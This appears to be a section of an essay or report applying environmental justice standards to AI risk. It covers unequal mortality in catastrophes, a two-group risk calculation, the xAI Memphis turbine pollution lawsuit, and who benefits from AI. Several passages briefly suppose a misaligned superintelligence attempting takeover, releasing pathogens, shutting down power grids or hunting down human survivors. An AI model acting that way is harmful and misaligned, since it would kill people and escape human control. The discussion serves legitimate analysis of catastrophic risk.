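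In *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, Curran (2013) criticized Beck for picturing risk as a single undifferentiated catastrophe. Most damage comes in degrees, and when it does, Curran argues, wealth matters more as risks multiply, because people with money can pay to reduce their own exposure while others have to live with the risks that remain. Curran's *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (2018) describes a move from rejecting class to the idea of "risk-class". Beck had already softened his position by 2010, when *Climate for Change, or How to Create a Green Modernity?* called climate change "both hierarchical and democratic". He put vulnerability at the center, since some countries can absorb a flood or a tornado while in others the same event leads to violence and the collapse of social order.

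Curran's diagnosis also helps with AI. Extinction really is a single undifferentiated catastrophe, so Beck's slogan fits it without exception. The more people survive a catastrophe, the less well the slogan fits.

Historians had a similar argument about climate change. Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote in *The climate of history* (2009) that climate change, unlike an economic crisis, leaves no lifeboats for "the rich and the privileged", citing drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighborhoods of California. He conceded that climate change would make inequality worse and that some people would gain from it for a time. He argued more broadly that historians need to think about humans as a species and not only as classes, because human life under any economic system depends on conditions such as a stable range of temperatures.

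Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg objected to this in *The geology of mankind?* (2014). They argued that inequalities among people, not humankind in general, created the fossil economy and keep it going, and that talking about the species as a whole hides those inequalities. They also rejected the remark about lifeboats, replying that the rich and privileged will have lifeboats for as long as there are human societies on Earth. Other critics agreed, including Jessica Barnes, who pointed out that a fire in a rich neighborhood is probably less devastating for households with insurance, fire protection and a car to flee in.

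Chakrabarty answered in *Whose Anthropocene?* (2016) that it was ironic for scholars on the left to share some rich people's assumption that the rich can buy their way out of any amount of warming. He wrote that runaway warming that led to a mass extinction would not serve the rich very well. A massive collapse of the human population would hurt the poor much more than the rich, but it would also deprive global capitalism of the cheap labor it depends on. He added that if only the poor were going to suffer, rich countries, which were "never known for their altruism", would have no selfish reason to act.

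The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Chakrabarty is talking about how much harm the rich would suffer, and his critics are talking about how much more the poor would suffer. Both can be high. The condition in Malm and Hornborg's reply matters a great deal for AI, because lifeboats that last only as long as human societies do are no help against extinction. The dispute is therefore about disasters with survivors, where both sides expect the poor to do worse, though how much worse is an empirical question.

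### How unequal the deaths might be

Murray, Lopez, Chin and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, estimated how many people a pandemic like that of 1918 would kill in the modern world. They calculated excess deaths from 1918 to 1920 in countries with good death registration, used regression to relate those deaths to income per head, and applied the relationship to the world of 2004. HealthDay's *New flu pandemic could kill 62 million people* reports that mortality in 1918 varied more than 30-fold across 27 countries and was highest in the poorer ones. It also reports that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people (range 51 to 81 million), 96 percent of them in the developing world.

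Most of the world's people lived there anyway, so the 96 percent needs converting into death rates. If the developing world had four-fifths of the population, then:

- relative death rate in developing countries: 96 ÷ 80 = 1.2
- relative death rate in developed countries: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2
- ratio: 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6

The projection depends heavily on the assumption that income protects people now as it did in 1918. CIDRAP reports in *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson noted that the model gives developed countries a third of their 1918 mortality, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". If their mortality were the same as in 1918 and nothing else in the projection changed, the ratio would fall from six to two.

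COVID-19 provides a check because it reached nearly every country within months. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* pooled 20 studies covering 79 countries and found about 136 excess deaths per 100,000 people in developing countries and 68 in developed ones, again a ratio of two. But upper-middle-income countries had the highest rate, about 150, ahead of lower-middle-income countries at about 133. The estimate for Africa was only 35, with a margin of error that extended below zero. Africa's population is young, which would have protected it from a virus that mostly killed old people, and many African countries record deaths poorly.

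In a famine, geography may matter more than income. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how crops, livestock and fisheries in each country would be affected if smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war blocked sunlight. They found more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Harvests would fail worst in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where many of the richest countries are, while Australia would do comparatively well.

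In a study in *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island nations where society might survive such a winter. They checked which ones could still feed themselves, then compared them on broader measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best, and the last two are poor. New Zealand, which they studied in detail, could grow enough food, but its energy supply has weak points and it cannot make many essential parts, so its society might still break down if trade stopped.

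A survivable catastrophe would therefore not always hit poor countries hardest. Within a country, money would probably still help. A rich person in Chicago might fly to New Zealand before the borders closed, while a poor one might not be able to leave the city.

### Who could protect themselves from AI

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable different actors are to 24 AI risks, on a scale from one to five. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to decisions by AI, got a median of four or five for nearly all the risks. AI developers typically got three or four, mostly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated least vulnerable, with a median of two for most risks.

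The four exceptions for these suppliers were environmental harm, flaws in the security of AI systems, weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities. The panel thought the last two were the risks most likely to cause catastrophic harm. The safest companies therefore lose some of their safety when the risks are most dangerous, as Beck would have predicted.

The panel rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable industries, and gave lower ratings to farming, manufacturing, restaurants, hotels and the arts, which use less AI. These ratings partly reflect exposure, because Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability to include how much an actor depends on AI. The experts did not compare rich people with poor people, or rich countries with poor ones, and 79 percent of them came from Europe or North America.

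Singh and Vale compare countries in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They argue that the usual picture of existential risk concentrates on "one-hit knock-outs" such as superintelligence and asteroids, and neglects how smaller hazards and weak institutions can combine to destroy a population. Poorer countries often lack the safety nets that would soften a shock. Their argument is a good reason to study vulnerability, but it stretches the word "existential" to cover disasters that ruin one population while others carry on. By the definitions used so far, those are survivable catastrophes or smaller harms. How well money would protect people depends on which kind of AI catastrophe occurs.

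In an engineered pandemic, money would help people avoid infection. People who can work from home, stock a second house with food and get the first doses of a vaccine would have a large advantage over nurses, drivers and market traders. They would have to isolate until a vaccine arrived, which took about a year for COVID-19 in rich countries and longer in most poor ones. The figures for 1918 may be a poor guide to a pathogen designed to be deadlier. If hospitals could do little for those who caught it, avoiding infection would matter more, and the gap between those who could isolate and everyone else might widen. But isolation depends on other people keeping the water and electricity on. If enough of them died or stayed home, people in well-stocked houses would be in danger too, so Chakrabarty's point about labor would apply literally.

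Attacks on power grids, payment systems and other infrastructure might hurt rich places first. An office worker on the thirtieth floor in Singapore depends on electricity for water, elevators and money, while a farmer with a well and a field of cassava might notice little in the first week. The expert panel's ratings by industry would roughly support this. Over a season, poor places could be hurt more, because a farm that uses no AI may still need diesel and fertilizer, and many poor countries import much of their grain. Within a city, people with cash, a car and somewhere to go would be better off from the start. Most households could hold out for days or weeks, and well-prepared ones for some months. If an attack on infrastructure led to a nuclear war, the famine estimates would be more relevant than those for influenza.

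Humans could also gradually lose control of the economy to AI. Saeri and colleagues summarize an argument that power is spread out today because economies, states and cultures need human labor, thought and consent. Strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose their force as AI replaces these human contributions. People who live on wages would lose their protection first, especially in countries without unemployment benefits. Owners of AI companies might stay comfortable for decades, as long as courts and police kept enforcing their property rights.

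Even so, their safety would depend on institutions that AI systems might eventually run. Beck described how pollution can make land worthless while the owner keeps the legal title, and shareholders could likewise end up owning companies they no longer control. AI could also weaken one of Chakrabarty's reasons for the rich to fear a collapse. If machines supplied the cheap labor, the rich would lose less when poor people die. This inference is not Chakrabarty's, but it suggests that the rich may have less self-interested reason to protect the poor as AI improves.

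A gradual loss of control could also end in extinction, and poor people might die decades earlier than rich ones. An analyst who compared only final death rates would miss this difference.

In a sudden extinction, nobody could protect themselves for long. If an AI system released several pathogens at once, people in remote or sealed places might outlive others by months. But a system acting to eliminate human rivals could search for these survivors, and one that took over farmland or blocked sunlight for its own purposes would leave them unable to grow food when they came out.

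Some rich people are preparing anyway. In 2017, Evan Osnos described one private shelter in *The New Yorker*, a former missile silo in Kansas that a businessman had turned into luxury apartments, with enough food and fuel for five years. A full floor was advertised at three million dollars. The shelter might get its owners through a pandemic if they reached it before catching the disease, but a nuclear winter could disrupt harvests for longer than the supplies last. A bunker is useless against a gradual loss of control, because there is no obvious moment to go inside. Owners would also need mechanics, doctors and perhaps guards, who would have their own families.

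Bunkers might matter more for the safety their owners expect than for the safety they provide. *A bunker of one's own* recounts the French philosopher Bruno Latour's hypothesis that economic elites are reluctant to deal with the damage to the biosphere because they expect their wealth to shelter them from it. The article itself calls the hypothesis quite strong, and buying a shelter may equally show that someone takes a danger seriously. If the hypothesis were true of people who run AI companies, though, they might accept more risk than if they expected to share everyone else's fate. A bunker could have that effect even if it would fail in a real catastrophe.

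### A calculation with two groups

Extinction and survivable catastrophes are both possible, so anyone who wants to compare people's risks has to combine them. Suppose that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction and a separate 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 2 percent of a rich group and 20 percent of a poor one. These numbers are invented. The chance of dying is then:

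- in the rich group: 2% + (5% × 2%) = 2.1%
- in the poor group: 2% + (5% × 20%) = 3.0%
- ratio: 3.0 ÷ 2.1 = 1.43

In this example, a survivable catastrophe kills poor people at ten times the rate of rich people, but poor people's overall risk of death is only 1.43 times as high. This is because most of the risk comes from extinction, which adds the same 2 percentage points to both groups. In general, if extinction has probability *e*, and the survivable catastrophe has probability *s* and kills a share *p* of the poor and *r* of the rich, the ratio of the two groups' risks is (*e* + *sp*) ÷ (*e* + *sr*). This ratio gets closer to one as *e* increases.

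| Chance of extinction | Rich group's risk | Poor group's risk | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.5 | 0.9 points |
| 2% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.43 | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 1.09 | 0.9 points |
| 90% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 1.01 | 0.9 points |

How disproportionate the burden looks therefore depends on how much of the risk people could survive. The last column shows why the ratio shouldn't be used alone. In every row, the poor group has nine more expected deaths per thousand people than the rich group, for the same reason. Raising the chance of extinction from 2 to 10 percent makes the ratio look much better without helping the poor. If safety research instead cut the chance from 2 to 1 percent, everyone would be safer, but the ratio would rise from 1.43 to 1.82. An agency that aimed only to reduce the ratio would have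 a reason to oppose that research.

The overall ratio also depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of the poor group die in the survivable catastrophe. This implies a ratio of ten between the two groups' death rates, which is less than the gap between India and Denmark in 1918 but more than the projection for 2004 implies. If 12 percent of the poor group died, a ratio of six, the overall ratio would be 1.24. With a ratio of two, as for COVID-19, the overall ratio would be 1.05, which an analyst could easily miss in real data.

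The two groups might also want different things from a government. In the original example, extinction accounts for about 95 percent of a rich person's risk and two-thirds of a poor person's. Suppose vaccines and food reserves could lower the poor group's death rate in a survivable catastrophe to the rich group's 2 percent. A poor person's risk would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 percent, while a rich person's would not change. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.9 points would help the poor person just as much and would also help the rich person. So rich people who cared only about their own survival would spend the money on preventing extinction. Poor people would be indifferent if the two programs cost the same, and would prefer the vaccines and food if those were cheaper.

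Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, and the estimates depend heavily on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The 21.5 percent that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous AI capabilities includes disasters that kill little more than a million people. Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters killing about 800 million or more produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the same date. The different thresholds explain only part of the gap, since the forecasters were also different people. But if many of the likelier disasters would leave most people alive, who dies in them will depend a lot on vulnerability.

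### If nobody survives

People who expect misaligned superintelligence, meaning a superintelligent system with goals that its developers did not intend, often think that vulnerability is irrelevant, because money, education and medical care would protect no one in the scenario they fear. On this view, asking who would suffer most may even do harm, by suggesting that better hospitals or a fairer distribution of shelters would solve the problem.

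Given their forecasts, they are right about the ratio. If the chance of extinction is 90 percent, the ratio is 1.01, and no plausible difference in vulnerability would change it much. Someone who assumes the same survivable catastrophe but puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent gets a ratio of 5.5. Both sides may agree about justice and about how unfair a pandemic would be, and disagree only about what AI is likely to do.

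Singh and Vale make the opposite complaint, that worrying about far-off AI apocalypses distracts people from the hazards that poor countries already face. Their examples show that some dangers from AI fall very unequally, but not that superintelligence is unlikely. If it did kill everyone, people in poor countries would die too.

The claim that superintelligence would spare nobody also covers only takeover attempts that succeed. A misaligned system might try to take control and fail, perhaps after releasing a pathogen or shutting down the power in several countries. Many of those who survived would do so because they had clean water, stored grain and a working clinic, which rich people are much more likely to have. A system that succeeded might still have a use for some humans, and who survived would then depend on its goals and might have little to do with wealth.

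## Whether AI's present local harms change the verdict

AI companies and their suppliers already harm people near power plants, mines and dumps. Environmental justice standards readily apply to these harms, because an analyst can compare the people who bear them with people who bear less. The best-documented case is in the Memphis area, on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has two data centers there, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which power its chatbot Grok.

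### The Memphis turbines

Connecting a large data center to the electric grid can take years. For its Colossus 2 data center, xAI instead set up its own power plant with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the Tennessee line. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no air permits. As Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The first turbines arrived that August, and by May 2026 they had a combined capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, comparable to the largest nuclear unit in the United States.

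Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. xAI does not publish the turbines' hourly emissions, and the nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometers away. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide within five kilometers of the turbines with the level 10 to 20 kilometers away. They then compared that difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the previous two years. For April to July, it was larger in 2026 by about half of the usual level near the site. Among 656 urban locations in the country, no other had such an anomalous increase in any year since 2020.

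The increase grew as xAI added turbines, extended downwind, and was larger when the wind was weak, all of which point to a source at the site. Two other power plants operate nearby, but they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

About 116,000 people live in what Qiang and colleagues call the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. They differ from the population of the two surrounding counties:

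| | Hotspot | Shelby County, Tennessee | DeSoto County, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 76% | 52% | 33% |
| Below the federal poverty line | 27% | 18% | 10% |

The ratio for Black residents is about 1.5 compared with Shelby County and 2.3 compared with DeSoto County. Both counties include part of the hotspot, so both figures slightly understate the difference. An analyst following EPA's guidance would have a difference to report with either comparison.

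The neighbors bear most of the nitrogen dioxide but not most of the modeled deaths. Qiang and colleagues estimated that each year the fleet emits about 1,900 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and the resulting particles cause about 4.4 premature deaths. These particles form slowly as the pollution travels, so only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometers of the site. Tennessee has 35 percent of all the deaths, Mississippi 18 percent, and other states the rest. The estimate leaves out ozone, particles that come straight from the turbines, and childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide, so it probably misses some of the harm near the site.

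Residents also had little say. Most people in the hotspot live in Tennessee, but Mississippi authorized the turbines. When members of the public brought up the turbines during the review of a permanent plant at the same site, the state agency declined to consider them because the turbines did not require a construction permit.

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. It alleged that they had installed at least 27 turbines without permits and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The fleet has since grown to 69 turbines, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*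 puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. That total is well above the satellite team's estimate, which is based on how much the turbines actually ran in spring and early summer.

xAI answered that it had relied on the regulator's view, and that the Constitution does not allow citizen groups to bring such suits. The Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and to have it dismissed. It also filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. In October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case at its request.

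On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, so the suit goes ahead. She agreed that the regulator had told xAI its position, but ruled that that position did not bind the court and that the turbines are not exempt from permits as mobile sources. SpaceX had not commented publicly on the ruling when Stan wrote about it. The regulator maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. In a separate suit over noise from the plant, xAI and SpaceX argue that several claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

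Much of this pollution is avoidable. Fourteen turbines in the Southaven fleet already have selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Across the state line, the permit for Colossus 1 requires it on all 15 turbines. Adding it to the rest of the Southaven fleet would prevent about 88 percent of the modeled deaths.

Whether the equipment looks worthwhile depends on whose deaths are counted and over how many years. Qiang and colleagues calculate that over the short time the turbines have left in Southaven, the health benefits of retrofitting them would be worth less than 8 percent of the cost. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, the benefits would be about one and a half times the cost. If Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, the benefits would be less than a third of the cost even over 30 years. A regulator could therefore do the arithmetic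 correctly and still decide against the equipment, and people in other states would bear most of the harm.

### Health costs across the country

Connecting a data center to the grid instead of running it on turbines might only move the harm. Qiang and colleagues found that each unit of electricity from the turbines does about 3.6 times as much damage through nitrogen oxides as grid power. But the total damage was about equal once they included sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, because coal plants on the grid emit a lot of both.

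*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Health-Informed Computing*, estimates this damage for all US data centers, including those that do little or no AI work. It counts pollution from the power plants that supply the data centers and from the data centers' own diesel generators, and assumes that the generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. It then uses COBRA, an EPA model, to estimate how far the pollution spreads, how many people in each county fall ill or die, and what this costs in dollars.

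Data centers caused an estimated 430 premature deaths in 2023 and a health cost of $6.7 billion, or $47 per household. Power plants accounted for more than nine-tenths of the cost. If data centers grow quickly, the annual cost could reach $20.9 billion by 2028, with about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. In 2023 data centers added only about 1.3 percent to the already large health cost of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings.

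The cost varies widely by county. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household was about seven times the national average and about 200 times that in the least affected county. Both figures are correct, but quoting only the second can make the burden look far more uneven. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply electricity to data centers in neighboring Virginia. The model has no detail below the county level, so it cannot show whether a poor neighborhood gets more pollution than a rich one a few miles away.

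AI also causes harm elsewhere in its supply chain. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) warns that building more AI infrastructure could add to conflicts over land, water and rare earth minerals. It also reports that discarded electronics release lead, mercury and cadmium, often near communities with little legal protection. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for training data. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reviews the literature and concludes that environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalized communities, while a few well-resourced actors get the benefits.

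### Does accumulated harm make extinction risk worse?

The ratio for extinction risk is still one, however unfair these harms are. To bring that risk under environmental justice standards, someone would have to show that the local harms change how we should judge it. Two arguments, both reconstructions, might show this.

The accumulation argument is that a new risk weighs more on people who already bear many others. This is a familiar idea in environmental justice, and CEQ's guidance told agencies to look for cumulative exposures. Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026) applies it to data centers, predicting that they will do the most harm in places that have had decades of industry, hazardous waste and freeway traffic. The county figures give this some support. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the health cost per household from data centers and that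 from burning fuel in general. Much of this correlation is expected because data centers use electricity from the same power plants, but it still means that the new pollution tends to go where there is already more pollution.

For pollution, the argument is partly medical, because dirty air is more dangerous to people who already have asthma or heart disease. An engineered pandemic that left survivors would also be more dangerous to people who were already ill. But extinction kills healthy and sick people alike. It may even take less from people who are already burdened, if we count the years they lose. If pollution has cut a woman's remaining life from 40 years to 35, extinction tomorrow would take 35 years from her and 40 from her healthier cousin.

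A prioritarian could answer that the woman has had a worse life so far, so the years ahead matter more in her case. That is a reason to give her loss extra weight, but it is hard to see how the extra weight could decide whether the risk is acceptable, since the cousin's loss would be enormous too.

Accumulation can matter if there is an absolute limit on the total risk that others may impose on one person. Suppose the limit is a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. Pollution already gives the woman a risk of 0.7 in 10,000 and her cousin a risk of 0.2 in 10,000, and AI adds an extinction risk of 0.5 in 10,000 for each of them. This brings the woman's total to 1.2, which is over the limit, and her cousin's to 0.7, so the same extinction risk wrongs the woman but not her cousin.

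Cleaner turbines could then change the verdict. If they cut the woman's risk from pollution to 0.1, her total would fall to 0.6 and the same extinction risk would be within the limit for both. This is odd, because whether a threat to humanity is acceptable would depend on the exhaust from a power plant. It also holds only when the extinction risk is very small. The forecasters' 3 percent would put both cousins far over the limit however clean the air was.

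### One project, two dangers

Economists call goods that come from the same source, such as wool and mutton from sheep, joint products. According to the joint-product argument, pollution and dangerous AI systems likewise come from the same projects. The turbines in Southaven power the computers that xAI uses for Grok, so one project worsens the air in south Memphis and adds to the danger that advanced AI poses to everyone. Haste may also contribute to both, since a company that cannot wait for a grid connection may be reluctant to wait for safety tests.

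The government's defense of the turbines links the local harm more closely to the catastrophic risk. In its motion to join the NAACP's suit, the Justice Department called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", and Lin reports that Grok has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran. On this view, the neighbors should put up with the pollution because the AI is powerful and important, but people also fear advanced AI because of its power.

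However, the two harms can be separated. Fitting better equipment to every turbine in Southaven would prevent most of the modeled deaths without changing the data center's computations. A new way of making AI systems safer could lower the risk of extinction without making the air in Memphis any cleaner. A company could also train a very dangerous system in an empty desert, entirely on solar power, without exposing anyone to local pollution. If extinction risk is unjust, it would be unjust there too, so local pollution cannot be what makes it unjust.

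The joint-product argument is stronger when the decision is whether to build data centers at all, or how fast. Fewer data centers would mean less pollution and perhaps slower progress toward dangerous systems. If so, a regulator who considered only air pollution would undervalue delay. The worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues advocate might also spare some communities a power plant, though that is not its purpose.

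A single permit probably has little effect on extinction risk. The NAACP has asked the court to stop xAI from running the turbines until they go through state permitting. If the NAACP succeeds, xAI could look for computing power elsewhere, and its competitors would carry on. Cleaning up a site might raise extinction risk slightly, by winning over neighbors who would otherwise block construction.

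### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics would rather keep extinction out of the discussion. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that existential risk grabs headlines and draws attention away from immediate problems, including how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. The neglected problems they list include biased algorithms, false information, lost creative work and threats to privacy. They note that technology leaders, who have a financial interest in AI, strongly influence the public debate about its ethics. They also argue that people who focus on the far future are too alike in background to speak for humanity.

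They propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside present harms, with special attention to disadvantaged groups. An editorial in *Nature* went further and urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debate handles risk, discusses that editorial.

People can work on both AI's local harms and its catastrophic risks. A Memphis resident can sue over turbines and support a treaty on superintelligence. Neither effort makes the other harder unless they compete for time, money or attention, and whether they do is an empirical question.

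Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw public attention away from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

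The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about legislators, who can pass only so many laws. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the effect on politics and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. It might still have grown faster without that discussion. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that cites the experiments, argues that people who are concerned about one danger from AI are usually concerned about others too.

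Money is different because a donor can spend it only once. Jecker and colleagues point out that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of prioritizing the long-term future, concedes that his view favors moving resources from present problems, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risks. Some of this shift probably does happen, and an experiment with headlines can't measure it. But it matters to the Memphis case only if the money would otherwise have gone to something like cleaner air or the NAACP's lawyers.

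Extinction risk also matters to people who aren't privileged. If all 4.4 modeled deaths from the turbines each year occurred among the hotspot's 116,000 residents, which greatly overstates their share, each resident would have about a 0.004 percent chance per year of dying this way. The forecasters' 3 percent risk of extinction this century is about 0.04 percent per year, or ten times as high. The comparison is rough, but someone who cares about the people of south Memphis has reason to care about both risks.

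If one concern crowds out the other in public campaigns, present harms may be crowding out catastrophic risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about closer harms, such as job loss. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*.

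People who fear extinction might therefore want to campaign against data centers alongside the people who live near them. The alliance could help both groups as long as they want the same projects stopped. But many of the residents might be satisfied if the company cleaned up its turbines and paid its share of the electricity bills, and the company could then go on using the data center to develop more powerful AI.

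## Whether those who bear the risk share the benefits

A landfill usually does a lot of harm to a few people and a little good to many. For this reason, the legal scholar Vicki Been, in *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?* (1993), calls it rational for people to oppose such a project near their homes even if they agree that society needs it somewhere. Extinction risk from AI partly reverses this pattern, because the danger reaches everyone while the largest financial gains go to relatively few owners. A risk can therefore be unfair under a standard that compares what people risk with what they gain, even if everyone bears the risk equally.

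### Burdens that match benefits

The philosopher Peter Wenz defended a standard of this kind in *Just Garbage* (1995). He was answering the argument that toxic waste ends up near Black neighborhoods because land there is cheap, so the racial pattern is only a side effect of economics. Wenz replied that a side effect is excusable only if the policy that causes it is permissible, and that imposing hazards on poor people is not permissible.

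Wenz's reason is the principle of commensurate burdens and benefits. *Environmental Racism*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his wording: "Other things being equal, those who derive benefits should sustain commensurate burdens." People who benefit from a harmful activity should bear the harm it causes, and those who benefit more should bear more, unless there is a good reason for an exception. Someone whose benefit harms nobody need not bear any burden for it. Wenz thought people benefit from toxic waste mainly by consuming the goods that factories make while producing it. Rich people consume more, so in his view they should live closer to the waste than poor people do.

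Wenz proposed a points system for distributing these facilities. A nuclear plant might be worth 25 points and a municipal garbage dump five. Every community would have to earn points, with credit for the facilities it already has, and wealthy communities would need more. To use invented quotas, suppose a poor town needs 10 points and a rich suburb needs 30. A poor town with two dumps would already meet its quota, while a suburb with nothing would have to accept a nuclear plant and a dump, or six dumps. Wenz expected the waste to shrink quickly because rich people control manufacturing, marketing and the media, and would find that they could do without most of it.

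To apply the principle to AI, an analyst needs to know who gains from it and how much, who bears which harms, and whether the gains and harms come from the same activity. For pollution from data centers, the points would work as Wenz intended, and the next set of gas turbines might go to a suburb where many shareholders live. For extinction risk, every community would get the same number of points, and no rule could shift more of the risk onto the people who gain the most. Under the principle, the mismatch between risks and gains would still be unjust, but the only remedies would be to reduce the risk or spread the gains.

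### A system that works to each person's advantage

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the claim that every individual has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He holds that other considerations can override this right, and he looks for the conditions under which they do.

A risk can be unjustified even if its total benefits exceed its total harms. A factory might benefit Sweden as a whole while people living nearby bear all the health risks and get little of the money. But requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would be too strict. It would ban nearly all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for a pedestrian. People can solve that problem by trading risks. Drivers accept danger from one another because each wants to drive. The risks traded can also differ, as when someone lives near a factory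 whose products she never uses but uses those of another factory far away.

Hansson therefore considers a rule that allows a risk if it belongs to a social system that works to the exposed person's advantage. But this rule would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives safely and very well. His final condition requires the risk to belong to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

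Checking whether those who bear the risk share the benefits takes more information than calculating the risk ratio. An analyst has to estimate how much better or worse off the system makes each exposed person, counting the risk, and decide what a fair share would be. Under this condition, a developer also has to explain why each particular person may be exposed to the risk, not just why AI is worth the risk for humanity.

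Someone who defends adding up all losses and gains could answer that they average out over many decisions. Hansson accepts this for cases such as seat belt laws, where the numbers are large enough to roughly predict yearly deaths, but denies it for extreme events such as nuclear war. Extinction is an even clearer case, since there would be no later decisions to make up for it.

The condition also leaves open what counts as the system. If it is modern technology as a whole, then vaccines, fertilizer and electric light all count as benefits, and almost everyone alive has gained. But people could then defend any dangerous project by citing the benefits of unrelated technology, such as penicillin. If the system is the development of frontier AI, only the benefits of that development count. The narrower reading is probably better here, because people could keep the benefits of existing technology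 without building superintelligence.

### Who gains from AI

In early 2026, 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2025, in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), were 24.7 and 14.1 percent. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, while the rate in the North stayed at about 1.8 times the rate in the South.

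The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report *The Next Great Divergence* puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion, with nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. If those countries have four-fifths of the world's population, people in developed countries are still about 1.7 times as likely to use AI, so the two sources roughly agree. The gap is much wider at the extremes, with two in three people using AI in some rich countries and about one in twenty in many of the poorest. Income doesn't explain all of the variation. The United States ranks only 21st in Microsoft's list, at 31.3 percent, and South Africa's 23.1 percent is above the world figure of 17.8 percent, as IT-Online reported.

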